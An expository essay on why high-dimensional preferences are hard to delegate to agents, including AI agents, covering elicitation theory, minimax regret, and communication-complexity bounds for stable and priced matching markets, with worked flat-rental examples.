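# High-dimensional preferences and the difficulty of delegating choices to an agent

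## Delegated choices and the dimension of a preference

Delegating a choice means letting someone else make it, such as a friend, a firm or an AI system. Economists call the person whose wishes count the principal and the one who chooses the agent. Some choices are harder to delegate than others, even to a capable and loyal agent. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on what AI agents may do to digital markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) observe that a home seller wants a high price and a quick sale, so the agent need only learn how much money the seller would give up for speed. A home buyer may care about location, commute, schools, safety, layout, style, the age of the building, price and resale value, among other things. Most people therefore find it easier to decide whom to sell to than which house to buy.

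Each such feature is an attribute. The dimension of a preference is the number of separate attributes, or combinations of attributes, needed to describe how the principal ranks the options. Shahidi and colleagues conjecture that the number of dimensions of preferences in a given setting is "a key predictor of agent adoption" there, and so of demand for agents. They don't give the direction of the relationship in that sentence, but their surrounding reasoning implies that adoption should be lower when preferences have more dimensions, because small errors in reporting such preferences can propagate and it becomes harder to get the agent to act as the principal would wish.

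This prediction is about what people adopt, not how well agents choose. It is also in tension with another part of the same chapter. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to catch on first in markets such as dating, job search and home buying, because the stakes are high, the candidates are many and most people enter these markets rarely. Choices in these markets are among the most high-dimensional that people make. Both claims can hold if a high dimension raises both the amount of work an agent saves and the risk that it picks wrongly, but then dimension alone does not determine whether people are more or less likely to adopt agents. The conjecture makes most sense when stakes and search effort are held equal.

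How much the principal delegates also matters. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a reply to the chapter, Rothschild distinguishes an agent that assists, say by drawing up a shortlist, from one that completes the transaction. Home buyers have long used human agents to draw up a shortlist, but few let the agent choose the house.

### Three flats and three attributes

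A tenant choosing a flat cares about rent, commute and quiet, and scores every flat from 0 to 10 on each, where 10 means cheapest, nearest to work or quietest. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person likes better. The tenant's utility function is u = 0.5 × rent + 0.3 × commute + 0.2 × quiet, where the coefficients are the weights the tenant gives the three attributes.

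| Flat | Rent | Commute | Quiet | Tenant's utility | Score with quiet left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 1 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6.6 | 5.6 |

The specification is whatever the principal tells the agent. Suppose the tenant asks for somewhere cheap and close to work, and gives the correct weights for both, but does not think to mention quiet. The agent ranks the flats by the last column and picks A, the worst flat for the tenant. Omitting quiet reversed the ranking, even though it carried only a fifth of the weight.

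What the tenant said is a stated preference. A revealed preference is one inferred from a person's actual choices. A tenant who has twice turned down a cheap flat on a noisy street probably cares about noise, whatever they wrote on the form. Neither kind of preference is a complete guide. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, note that a statement can in principle be arbitrarily precise if the person is able to write it, while a limited number of choices usually fits more than one preference. For example, a tenant who picks B over A might want the quiet or the short commute.

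Counting attributes can overstate the difficulty. The nominal dimension here is three, but the attributes move together in this market: each extra point on commute raises the quiet score by two points and lowers the rent score by one. Substituting rent = 14 − commute and quiet = 2 × commute − 9 into the utility function reduces it to u = 5.2 + 0.2 × commute, so "nearest to work" ranks all three flats correctly. The effective dimension, meaning the number of underlying factors needed to reproduce the ranking nearly as well, is one.

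That reduction depends on which flats are on the market as much as on the tenant. A cheap, silent flat D at the far end of the train line might score 9, 3 and 9. Its overall score would be 7.2, higher than all the others, but the nearest-to-work rule would rank it last. Attributes can also interact (a long commute may be tolerable only if the flat is quiet), which raises the count. The home buyer's dozens of factors might reduce to a handful or might not. Shahidi and colleagues do not say which count they mean, so anyone testing the conjecture has to choose one.

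People may also choose without weights. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) described choosers who search until an option reaches an aspiration level, such as a house seller who will accept any offer above $15,000. This strategy is now called satisficing. The chooser can set a separate minimum for each attribute, as Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) explain in *Satisficing*. An agent then needs only a list of these minimums.

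### How a loyal agent goes wrong

According to Shahidi and colleagues, an agent that is trying to serve its principal can still fail in two ways. The principal may be unable to say fully or consistently what they want (an articulation limit), or the agent may misread what the principal did say, through bad inference or hallucination (a synthesis limit). The tenant who forgot about quiet ran into an articulation limit. If the tenant had asked for quiet, and the agent had avoided flats above bars but ignored thin walls, most people would call that a failure of synthesis. The distinction is not sharp, since either a fuller request or a question from the agent would have prevented the mistake.

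Articulation limits have several causes. Sometimes the principal could state every preference, but doing so would take an absurd amount of effort. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of ranking the whole Netflix catalogue. Sometimes the principal fails to foresee a case. Ellis and Huang imagine a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., without ruling out a non-refundable ticket or an extremely long layover, and gets both. People also differ in how well they can instruct a machine. *Agentic Interactions* (2026), a study of agents that negotiate on written instructions, calls this skill "machine fluency".

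Sometimes a principal has no settled preference to report. Rothschild argues that when an agent fails to infer what its principal wants, it is often because the principal's own idea of it is vague or changing, and that the agent may do more good by helping the principal work it out. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to get good at this. Their home-buying assistant notices that a buyer keeps favouring houses with large windows near parks, and raises it with the buyer. If such help works well enough, a high dimension stops being much of an obstacle, because the principal no longer has to articulate the preference alone. This possibility is probably the best argument against Shahidi and colleagues' own conjecture.

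In the textbook principal-agent problem, by contrast, the agent has interests of its own. Jensen and Meckling (1976), whose account *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to AI, split the cost of delegation into the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on assurances, and a residual loss, which is the value lost because the agent's decisions still differ from those the principal would have made. The usual remedy is a better incentive. In one standard case, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) recount in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, the principal sells the whole project to an agent who knows its costs, does not mind risk and can afford the price. The agent then keeps the returns and so has every reason to choose well.

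No such contract would help the tenant, because an estate agent whose entire fee depended on the tenant's happiness would still not know about the noise. The residual loss in the example, 6.8 − 6.2 = 0.6, arises without any conflict of interest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield trace such gaps to the reasons contracts are incomplete: nobody can think of every contingency, drafting takes effort, and some things are hard to describe. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete, but it doesn't cover the case where a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, extend the comparison to AI systems that shop for people. They argue that specifying one's preferred choices over a high-dimensional set of options is generally as infeasible as writing a complete contract. They leave open whether agents should hand more decisions back when preferences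 are more complex.

The assumption that an agent is loyal is strong, even for software. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) models a search in which the user knows the utility function u but not which options exist, while the AI agent knows the options but not u. The user reports some function u′, and the agent returns the available option with the highest value of u′ minus a penalty that its designer built in. The user may gain by misreporting u to offset the penalty, but may lose if the available options are not the ones the user expected. An ordinary gap in the user's description can also create a conflict of interest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an agent working towards a misspecified goal does well by its own measure at the principal's expense. So a person who refuses to delegate may be able to describe a preference easily but distrust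 the agent or the company behind it.

### When the options are people

Matching problems, in which people look for partners, jobs or service providers, are the hardest case for the conjecture. *The Theory and Practice of Market Design*, Roth's Nobel lecture (2012), contrasts these markets, where "you also have to be chosen", with the stock exchange. Somebody who buys 100 shares there does not have to convince the seller that they will take good care of them, because the trade depends only on price. Stanford sets a tuition that leaves far too many applicants and then chooses among them, rather than raising it until just enough willing students remain.

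The home seller's preference has so few dimensions because the offer price stands in for nearly everything about the buyer. Without a price, the seller's ranking would depend on the buyer's whole character. An agent in a matching market also needs to know both what its principal wants and what the other side wants and would see in the principal. An error about either can lead to a bad match. Price matters very little in matches between partners, somewhat in matches between employers and workers, and perhaps more than anything else in choosing a plumber.

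*College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 1962) introduced the central idea of matching theory, stability, and a procedure for finding a stable matching. A matching is stable if no two people both prefer each other to their own partners. In the procedure, everyone on one side proposes to their first choice. Each person on the other side holds on to the best proposal so far, without accepting it, and rejects the rest. Those who were rejected propose to their next choice, and this repeats until there are no more proposals to make. The held proposals then become matches, which is why the procedure is called deferred acceptance. The outcome is always stable, because if John prefers Mary to his own match, he has already proposed to her and she has rejected him for someone she likes better. With n people on each side, the procedure takes at most n² − 2n + 2 rounds, and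 every proposer does at least as well as in any other stable matching.

All of this assumes complete rankings, and producing them is the hard part for an agent. Shahidi and colleagues think this burden explains why platforms such as Upwork and Tinder rely on simple recommendations, and they hope that AI agents will lift it by deriving rankings from descriptions in plain language. In the best-known success of deferred acceptance, participants form their preferences themselves and delegate only the pairing. Most American doctors find their first job through a clearinghouse that has used an equivalent procedure since the early 1950s, as Roth (2007) recounts in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*. Students rank only the hospital programmes where they have had an interview, and hospitals rank only the students they have met. Some participants may still have reason to misreport their preferences,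 since Roth proved that no procedure which always yields a stable matching can make honest reporting the best policy for everyone.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The conjecture is that more dimensions make a preference harder to convey, that a worse description leads to worse choices, and that people who expect worse choices keep the task for themselves. Formal models can prove that one of these claims holds under given assumptions, and how strongly, but they can't prove how many dimensions real preferences have. In Liang's model of searching through imperfect AI representations of people, the harm from those imperfections depends on the number of dimensions. Shi's analysis of matching markets depends on whether preferences are "easy to describe", meaning that answers to a standard questionnaire predict them accurately enough.

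Ellis and Huang had each participant choose between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent. They gave the choices to one copy of a language model and the instructions to another, and checked which copy better predicted the same person's later choices. The person and the model were the same in both cases, so a difference in accuracy comes from the form of the information. Ellis and Huang suggest that people may find it harder to articulate their preferences as decisions become higher-dimensional, but their design does not test this because every task was a choice between two lotteries. A direct test would vary the number of attributes and hold the stakes constant.

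Prediction studies measure how well data about people forecast what they choose. If a short questionnaire forecasts well, the effective dimension of their preferences cannot be very high. A poor forecast is harder to interpret, because high dimension, missing data and inconsistent choices all produce one. Forecasts should also be compared with human predictions, since a mediocre forecast may still beat a friend's. Rothschild complains that researchers tend to compare AI agents with near-omniscient ideals, when the fair comparison is with the people the agents would assist or replace.

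Adoption can be observed only in what people actually hand over, and choices that differ in dimension usually differ in other ways too. A house purchase is rare, expensive and full of human intermediaries, while a weekly grocery order is none of these, so a gap in adoption between the two has many possible causes. Researchers can at least ask people for their reasons in surveys. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults on 45 scenarios from nine areas of life and found that their willingness to delegate varied a good deal with the task. It was higher among people who trusted the AI, had used it for that task before or expected to save money, and lower among those who worried about losing personal fulfilment. That worry is a rival explanation to dimension, since somebody may want to choose their own partner even if the right one could be described in a few words.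 A survey answer about delegation is also a stated preference, with the same weakness as the tenant's request for somewhere cheap and close to work.

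## The theory of how many questions it takes to describe a preference

Suppose an agent knows nothing about its principal's tastes and can only ask yes-or-no questions. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to rank three flats, and n! ways to rank n options. Each answer can at best halve the number of remaining rankings, so the agent needs at least log₂(n!) answers to find the right one. That is three questions for three flats and about 214 for 50. Standard sorting methods come close to this minimum if the principal answers consistently.

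Few tenants would answer 214 questions, but someone who cares about only a few attributes could never produce most of the 50! rankings. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) calculated how many rankings such a person could produce. They treat each option as a point in a space with d dimensions, one per attribute. The person has an ideal point in that space and prefers options closer to it. A weighted sum like the tenant's fits the same model. With n options, the number of possible rankings then grows like n^(2d), much more slowly than n!. For 50 options, their formula gives 1,226 rankings with one attribute, 731,326 with two and about 283 million with three. The minimum number of questions is then 11, 20 or 29, respectively.

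Adding attributes raises this minimum only up to a point. With 49 attributes, every ranking of 50 options is possible, so further attributes add no new rankings to tell apart and the minimum stays at about 214 questions. For a shortlist of five flats, seven well-chosen comparisons are always enough, however many things the tenant cares about.

### How each answer cuts the space of weights

The tenant is choosing between flats A, B and C, and the agent knows every flat's scores for rent, commute and quiet but not the weights the tenant gives them. If no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1, each possible set of weights is a point in a triangle. The corners represent tenants who care only about rent, only about commute or only about quiet.

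The agent asks whether the tenant prefers flat A (9, 5 and 1) or flat B (6, 8 and 7). Call the weights r, c and q. The tenant prefers A if 9r + 5c + q is greater than 6r + 8c + 7q, which simplifies to r > c + 2q. The line r = c + 2q cuts off the rent corner, a sixth of the triangle. The tenant says B, so the agent discards that sixth. If the tenant had said A, the agent would have discarded the other five sixths.

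Further questions about A, B and C would add no information. Comparing C with either of the others produces the same line, because the differences between the three flats' scores are proportional. The first answer therefore implies the ranking B, C, A. Comparing flat D (9, 3 and 9) with B produces a new line. The tenant prefers D, and the two answers leave about 40 per cent of the triangle.

With more attributes, the triangle becomes a solid and the lines become planes, but the procedure is the same. The planes for all possible pairs of options divide the space into cells, and each cell corresponds to one ranking. Jamieson and Nowak's method takes the options in random order and asks about a pair only if earlier answers leave the result open. Once the agent has ranked k options, the cell that fits the answers so far is small. The chance that the plane for a comparison with a new option cuts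 through this cell is roughly 2d/k², up to a constant. There are k such comparisons, so placing the new option takes about 2d/k questions. The total over all n options is on the order of d log n. In simulations with 100 options and between one and 100 attributes, the method never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum.

The reduction in questions depends on choosing them well. Fifty options form 1,225 pairs. An agent that asked about a random half of them would determine a three-attribute ranking at most one time in eight, because those pairs would have to include every comparison that borders the right cell. Jamieson and Nowak compare their method to an eye test, in which the doctor finds one prescription among millions by asking "better or worse?" a handful of times. The doctor can do this because they know how prescriptions relate to each other. The d log n figure is an average,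 and some arrangements of options require at least n − 1 questions even with two attributes.

An agent that will face new options later needs the weights themselves, and estimating them precisely takes more questions when there are many of them. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proves that locating d weights to within an error e takes at least on the order of d log(1/e) answers in the worst case. The proof is another counting argument. Since the weights add up to 1, only d − 1 of them are free, and the agent has to tell apart roughly (1/e)^(d−1) sets of weights. If each question has three possible answers (the first option, the second, or too close to call), then Q questions can produce at most 3^Q different records. If there are fewer records than sets of weights, two people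 with quite different weights would give identical answers, and any estimate would be wrong for at least one of them.

With yes-or-no answers, cutting the error to a tenth of its size raises the minimum number of questions by about 3.3 for each free weight, or about 7 extra questions for three attributes and 96 for thirty. The number of extra questions grows only linearly with the number of attributes.

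### When attributes interact

All of this assumes that each attribute adds to utility independently of the others. A tenant who minds a long commute only if the flat is noisy has a preference that no set of weights on the separate attributes can describe. With d yes-or-no attributes, a utility function that allows for every interaction needs a coefficient for each attribute, each pair, each triple and so on, for a total of 2^d − 1.

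| Attributes | Coefficients with no interactions | With pairs only | With every interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 31 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 |
| 30 | 30 | 465 | 1,073,741,823 |

Most real preferences probably fall well short of the last column. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) models customers choosing a rental car with 26 attributes and almost 62 billion possible combinations. It writes the customer's utility as a sum of 36 parts, each involving at most five attributes, and so needs only 435 numbers, though that is still too many to ask about one by one.

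A preference without such structure takes far more questions to describe. A bundle of goods is in effect a list of yes-or-no attributes, one for each good, so the last column of the table also counts the values a bidder would have to report in an auction where any combination may be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proves that no procedure avoids this in general, because finding the best division of L goods between two people requires at least as much communication as one person's complete list of values, even if both are honest. Accepting a somewhat worse division doesn't help much. Selling everything as a single lot to the higher bidder guarantees half of the greatest possible total value, but guaranteeing any more than half takes at least 155 million bits when there are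 30 goods.

This result concerns two people, but a single principal also faces a difficulty, because they usually don't know what is available and so can't just name their favourite combination. The principal knows which combinations are acceptable, the agent knows which ones exist, and they have to find one that is both. Computer scientists call this problem set disjointness, and in the worst case the communication it requires grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations. Zilberstein and colleagues use it to prove their own exponential lower bound, for two people about whom the agent knows only that they never prefer less of anything. The worst case requires an enormous market, though, and if only 50 flats are available, the agent can show the tenant all of them.

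The other way to keep the number of questions manageable is to know in advance what kind of preference the person has. If the goods are substitutes, so that a higher price for one never reduces the demand for another, Nisan and Segal show that one price per good is enough and that these prices can be found with a manageable amount of communication. Under the weaker assumption of diminishing returns, where each good is worth less the more the person already has, finding the exact optimum still takes an exponential amount of communication.

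### Noisy answers and missing attributes

A long list of attributes therefore doesn't by itself make a preference hard to describe. A preference over thirty attributes whose values add up is easier to describe than one over ten attributes that interact freely. But the counts so far also assume that people answer correctly and that the agent has data on everything they care about.

If each answer has an independent chance p of being wrong, the agent can repeat each question and take the majority answer. Jamieson and Nowak show that the number of questions rises in proportion to 1/(1 − 2p)², so the agent needs about 1.6 times as many for people who are wrong 10 per cent of the time and 25 times as many for people who are wrong 40 per cent of the time. Repetition doesn't help if a person gives the same wrong answer every time, as one would expect of an individual but not of a crowd. In that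 case, Jamieson and Nowak can guarantee only an approximately correct ranking.

When answers are noisy, closely matched options take more comparisons to tell apart. According to *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016), if the comparisons are fixed in advance, halving the gap between the last option to make a shortlist and the first to miss it quadruples the number of comparisons needed. But confusing two options that are almost equally good does little harm.

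Missing attributes are more serious. Comparisons have an advantage over written instructions, because people can choose between two flats without being able to say why. The tenant who forgot to mention quiet would still pick B over A. But if the listings record only rent and commute, the agent learns that 6r + 8c is greater than 9r + 5c and concludes that the tenant cares more about commute than rent, when the opposite is true. Further questions might show that the tenant's answers don't fit any pair of weights, but the agent can't learn from them that the missing attribute is quiet. In a search for a partner, the missing attribute might be whether two people make each other laugh, which no profile records.

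Jamieson and Nowak found something similar when they used their method to place 100 sounds in a space of two or three dimensions, based on human judgements of how alike the sounds were. Even with all the judgements, the positions disagreed with the listeners on 21 to 23 per cent of pairs. Asking only 15 to 19 per cent of the questions raised the error to about 30 per cent. So most of the error came from listeners' inconsistency or from features the space left out, and less of it from the skipped questions.

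### Choosing well without a full description

An agent can choose well without describing a preference. Even if it knows nothing about the attributes, it can find the best of 50 options with 49 comparisons, since each comparison eliminates one option. If it knows the attributes, it can often stop much sooner.

Boutilier and colleagues propose a rule called minimax regret. For each option, the agent calculates the most the principal could lose by getting it instead of the best option, under any utility function that fits the answers so far. It then picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss. If that loss is still too large, it asks another question.

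For flats A, B and C, the agent can apply the rule before asking anything. A tenant who cared only about quiet would lose 6 points by getting A instead of B. The most anyone could lose is 3 by getting B and 2 by getting C, so the agent picks C. The actual tenant would lose only 0.2. If the agent first asks whether the tenant prefers A or B, the answer rules out only a sixth of the triangle, but B is the best of the three under all the weights that remain.

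The simplest questioning strategy that Boutilier and colleagues consider repeatedly halves the range of the most uncertain coefficient. For a fixed precision, the number of questions it needs is roughly proportional to the number of coefficients. They got much better results by asking only about coefficients that affect the current best option or its strongest alternative. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies the same idea to an agent that plans a sequence of actions without knowing how much its user values each one. In simulations, the agent found a near-optimal plan after fewer than 50 questions, less than one per unknown value. It asked nothing about most of the values and up to eight questions about a few important ones. Proving that the plan was near-optimal took more questions than finding it.

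This is a strong reply to the claim that high-dimensional preferences are hard to delegate, but Boutilier and colleagues assume that people can answer the questions fairly comfortably, and set aside people who answer inconsistently or only work out what they want along the way. The guarantee also covers only the options available when the agent asked, so if flat D comes on the market, the agent has to go back to the tenant.

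### Attributes that move together

Correlated attributes can also save questions, as they did with flats A, B and C. *Multi-Dimensional Matching in Market Design* (Aldridge, 2026) uses this to match people to schools, jobs or courses. People report how much they value each feature, which is less work than ranking every option when there are few features and many options. The procedure uses singular value decomposition to find the one combination of features that accounts for most of the variation among the options. It scores every person and every option on that combination, sorts both lists and pairs them off from the top. In simulations this achieved 99 per cent of the best possible welfare, measured as the product of everyone's gains over a random assignment.

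The shortcut works when one combination of features dominates, but it can still assign someone the option they like less. Aldridge's follow-up, *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026), includes an example with two people and two options, whose features are (8.0, 0.7) and (4.0, 5.0). The leading combination accounts for about 85 per cent of the variation. One person values the options at about 6.0 and 6.4, so they prefer the second, but the procedure assigns them the first. They could get the second by misreporting their preferences. This can happen because the features on which options differ most are not always the ones a person cares about most. The procedure also assumes that features add up, so it does not help when they interact.

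### Forty questions about heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues tested a question-asking algorithm by using it to learn how people weigh six goals of the American system for allocating donor hearts: years of life gained per heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a heart within a year, transplant rates for socio-economically disadvantaged patients, transplant rates for patients who are biologically hard to match, and the distance that hearts travel. Each question showed two hypothetical results of the whole system, with figures for all six goals, and participants chose one or said it was too close to call.

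The algorithm has two phases. For up to 30 questions, it tracks all the weights that fit the answers so far and picks each new question to cut through the middle of them. This narrows the possible weights quickly but can stall before they are precise enough. The second phase starts from a list of millions of candidate weights and removes those that the first phase ruled out. It then repeatedly draws a sample from the list, asks the participant enough questions to sort the sample, and uses the resulting order to delete every candidate that is no better than the current leader. In simulations with six attributes, the combined method needed fewer questions than either phase alone, and choosing questions at random had not reached the target after 250 questions.

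The 26 people who finished answered an average of 39.8 questions (range 17 to 74) for a target error of 0.05. The counting argument gives a minimum of about 14 questions for six weights at that precision, if one ignores its unspecified constant. Each participant then answered ten more questions as a test. The learned weights predicted 75.8 per cent of these answers, or 80.0 per cent excluding those too close to call.

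The errors could come from noise or from interactions that six weights can't capture, but noise seems more likely to explain most of them. When Zilberstein and colleagues also accepted predictions that were wrong by no more than 0.1 in utility, agreement rose from 80.0 to 93.6 per cent. A looser standard was bound to raise agreement somewhat, but strong interactions should have produced more large errors. The researchers also gave three language models the answers of the 13 participants who had written explanations, along with those explanations. The models could have used interactions in their predictions, yet the best of them predicted 79.2 per cent of the test answers, against 82.3 per cent for the weights. The difference is only four answers out of 130, so it doesn't show that the weights were better, but it gives no sign that they missed much.

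These participants came from academic communities, and more than half had doctorates. Another 22 people gave up after an average of 8.3 questions, and the results exclude them. So nearly half of those who started did not finish describing a preference with only six attributes, which the researchers had already named.

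## The theory of how much a matching market must communicate

Even an agent that knows exactly what its principal wants can't arrange a good match alone, because only the other people in the market know whom they would choose. Communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, is the study of how much information people have to exchange to solve a problem when each of them knows only part of what is needed.

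In the basic model, Alice knows one thing, Bob knows another, and they want to answer a question that depends on both. They follow a protocol, a set of rules that fixes who sends the next message and what it contains, given what the sender knows and the messages so far. Each protocol is measured by the number of bits (yes-or-no answers) that Alice and Bob exchange in the worst case. The communication complexity of the question is the smallest such number among all protocols that answer it. Any computation Alice and Bob do on their own isn't counted.

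Suppose Alice and Bob want to know whether they have a free day in common next month. Bob can send 30 bits, one for each day, and Alice can compare them with her diary. This is another case of set disjointness, so the number of bits must grow in proportion to the number of days. That remains true even if they may toss coins and give the wrong answer a third of the time.

### Why stable matchings take so many messages

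A matching is stable only if, for every man and woman who are not matched to each other, at least one would turn the other down. With n people on each side there are n(n − 1) such pairs, or almost 100 million when n is 10,000. Segal (2007), in *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets*, showed that verifying a choice generally means verifying that it is each person's best option within some set of alternatives. For stable matchings, the number of bits this takes grows at least in proportion to n², or in proportion to n per person.

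*A Stable Marriage Requires Communication* (Gonczarowski, Nisan and colleagues, 2014) gave a much simpler proof, based on set disjointness. Suppose Ann is matched with Dan, Beth with Ed and Cleo with Finn. Alice, who knows the women's preferences, lists every couple, such as Ann and Ed, in which the woman prefers that man to her partner. Bob, who knows the men's preferences, lists every couple in which the man prefers that woman to his partner. The matching is stable exactly when no couple is on both lists. Any two lists are possible, because a woman may rank any set of other men above her partner, and a man any set of other women. With n women and n men, checking stability is therefore as hard as deciding whether two arbitrary sets drawn from n(n − 1) items overlap.

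Finding a stable matching is no easier. Suppose everyone would rather be single than accept anyone they like less than their current partner. If the two lists overlap, the current matching is unstable. If they don't, it is the only stable matching. The same people find partners in every stable matching, so in any other one everyone would have a partner at least as good as their current one. The current matching would then be the worst stable matching for both the women and the men. But the worst stable matching for the women is always the best for the men, so the current matching would be both the best and the worst for the men, and there can't be another. Anyone who finds a stable matching can therefore tell whether the lists overlap by checking whether it is the current one.

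Deferred acceptance, Gale and Shapley's proposal procedure, comes close to this minimum. It needs at most about n² proposals, each taking about log₂ n bits to name somebody. The worst case is then n log n bits per person, about enough to send a complete ranking of the other side. Gonczarowski and colleagues leave open whether a better protocol could remove the factor of log n. *A Quadratic Lower Bound for Stable Roommates Solvability* (2025) extends the set-disjointness argument to markets where anyone may pair with anyone.

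Accepting an approximately stable matching may reduce the communication needed, depending on how approximation is measured. One measure is the number of couples who would have to split up to reach a stable matching. Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that, for any fixed fraction below half, finding a matching in which at most that fraction of couples would have to split up still takes on the order of n² bits in total. Another measure is the number of blocking pairs, which are pairs of people who would leave their partners for each other. Some matchings have only one blocking pair even though every couple would have to split up to reach a stable matching.

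Checking that blocking pairs are rare takes little communication, because Alice and Bob can test a random sample of couples using about log n bits for each. The same paper left open whether they can also find such a matching with far fewer than n² bits. *A Few Shared Random Bits Suffice for Constant-Round Almost Stable Matching* (Chang and Chatterjee, 2026) shows that they can find one in a number of rounds that does not depend on n. But in each round everyone may send a message to everyone on their list, so this result doesn't bring the total number of bits below n².

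Identifying even a small fixed share of the couples in a stable matching takes on the order of n² bits. A market therefore can't guarantee a stable result if it lets some people make binding commitments before nearly everyone has reported their preferences. Finding a matching that comes close to the highest total value takes only about n log n bits in total, so the larger requirement is specific to stability.

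### Signals that reduce the cost to the square root of n

The worst case involves unusual preferences. If every ranking is random, deferred acceptance makes only about n log n proposals, or roughly nine per proposer when n is 10,000. The number also depends on which side proposes. With random preferences and one more firm than workers, each worker needs to send about log n applications if workers propose, but each firm needs to make about n/log n offers if firms propose, which is more than 1,000 when n is 10,000.

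Real preferences have more structure than random or arbitrary ones. *Clearing Matching Markets Efficiently* (Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues, 2020) models a market in which each firm values a worker by adding two scores, one systematic and one idiosyncratic. The systematic score reflects things like education and experience, and both the firm and the worker know it. The idiosyncratic score is drawn independently at random for each pair of firm and worker. Systematic scores must lie within a limited range, and idiosyncratic scores must sometimes be very high, so a firm that considers many workers finds a few it likes unusually well. Workers may have any preferences.

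In their protocol, each firm first sorts workers into groups with similar systematic scores. It then signals to its favourite workers in each group, choosing a number proportional to √n. Workers apply to firms in order of preference, as in deferred acceptance, but only to firms that have signalled to them or whose minimum systematic score they meet. Each firm raises its minimum as qualified workers apply. With high probability, every application these rules prevent would have failed, so the protocol produces the same stable matching as deferred acceptance. It requires about √n bits of communication per person, ignoring powers of log n.

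No protocol can do much better in every market of this kind. Ashlagi and colleagues give an example in which each person finds a random √n of the n people on the other side acceptable. With n = 10,000, that is 100 people, each of whom has a one in 100 chance of finding that person acceptable too. So the average person has one mutually acceptable partner among the 10,000. The obvious method is for everyone to list their 100 names, and Ashlagi and colleagues prove that every protocol needs at least on the order of √n bits per person.

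Constant factors matter at realistic market sizes. *Communication Requirements and Informative Signaling in Matching Markets* (Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, uses the square root alone to estimate hundreds of interactions per participant in a market with tens of thousands of participants. In the 2020 proof's protocol, a firm raises its minimum after every 3e√n ln n qualified applications, where n counts both workers and firms. With 5,000 workers and 5,000 firms, that is about 7,500 applications, more than there are workers, so no firm would ever raise its minimum. Smaller constants might well work in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

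The same problem affects a faster protocol in that paper, for markets where everyone agrees on broad tiers of desirability and has random tastes within each tier. It needs only two rounds of messages, and the communication per person grows no faster than (log n)⁴. For large enough n, (log n)⁴ is far below √n, but for n = 10,000 it is about 7,200 (with natural logarithms), while √n is 100.

### Prices and a tolerance for second best

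Someone who needs a plumber can offer more money to get a better one, and probably won't switch plumbers for a tiny gain. Shi (2023), in *Optimal Matchmaking Strategy in Two-sided Marketplaces*, includes both facts in a model with n customers and n service providers, based on Shapley and Shubik's 1971 assignment game. Each customer puts a value on being served by each provider, and each provider has a cost of serving each customer, all between 0 and 1. If a repair is worth 0.8 to the customer and costs the plumber 0.3, the match creates a surplus of 0.5. At a price of 0.5, the customer gains 0.3 and the plumber gains 0.2.

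Shi counts an outcome as good if nobody loses by taking part and no customer and provider could each gain more than a small amount ε by switching to each other. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the same customer could create a surplus of 0.6 with a second plumber. If the customer now gains 0.3 and the second plumber gains 0.25, switching would add only 0.05 in total, or 0.025 each if they split it equally, which is too little to count. In any good outcome, the average gain per person is within ε of the highest possible.

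At the start, only customers know their values and only providers know their costs. The platform knows what both have entered in questionnaires and profiles, which narrows each value and cost to a range with known probabilities. The rest is idiosyncratic, and in the basic model it is drawn independently for every customer and provider.

A preference is easy to describe if the true value has a good chance of being almost as favourable as the questionnaire allows. Shi measures this with a number called the preference density. For providers, it is the largest d such that every provider's cost of serving every customer has a probability of at least d of being within ε of its lowest possible level. The customers' density is defined the same way, but for values within ε of their highest possible level.

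Suppose customers do the searching. Each one contacts the provider who would be best if costs were as low as they could be. The provider either accepts, dropping any earlier customer and asking for a gain ε higher next time, or refuses and states the actual cost. Customers without a provider keep looking until they find one or nobody is worth contacting. With high probability, customers make at most 2/(εd) contacts each on average, where d is the providers' density and 1/ε is a whole number. For ε = 0.1 and d = 0.5, the bound is 40 contacts per customer, regardless of the number of providers.

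The number of bits grows with the market only because it takes about log₂ n bits to identify one of n providers. Each person therefore needs to communicate on the order of log n bits. Shi also proves that no protocol can improve on this order in general, since a customer with only one suitable provider has to identify that provider.

| Bits per person grow like | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 | Kind of matching and preferences |
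|---|---|---|---|
| n | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | Exactly stable, any preferences |
| √n | 100 | 1,000 | Exactly stable, independent idiosyncratic tastes on one side |
| log₂ n | 13 | 20 | Nearly stable with prices, at least one side easy to describe |

The table ignores constants and, in the second row, powers of log n. The saving in the last row depends on the easy descriptions. Shi shows that when neither side is easy to describe, some markets need at least on the order of √n bits per person, even with prices and a tolerance for small losses. An appendix derives the same results for markets without prices, such as dating, where the protocols help people estimate whom they can realistically get.

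### Who should search

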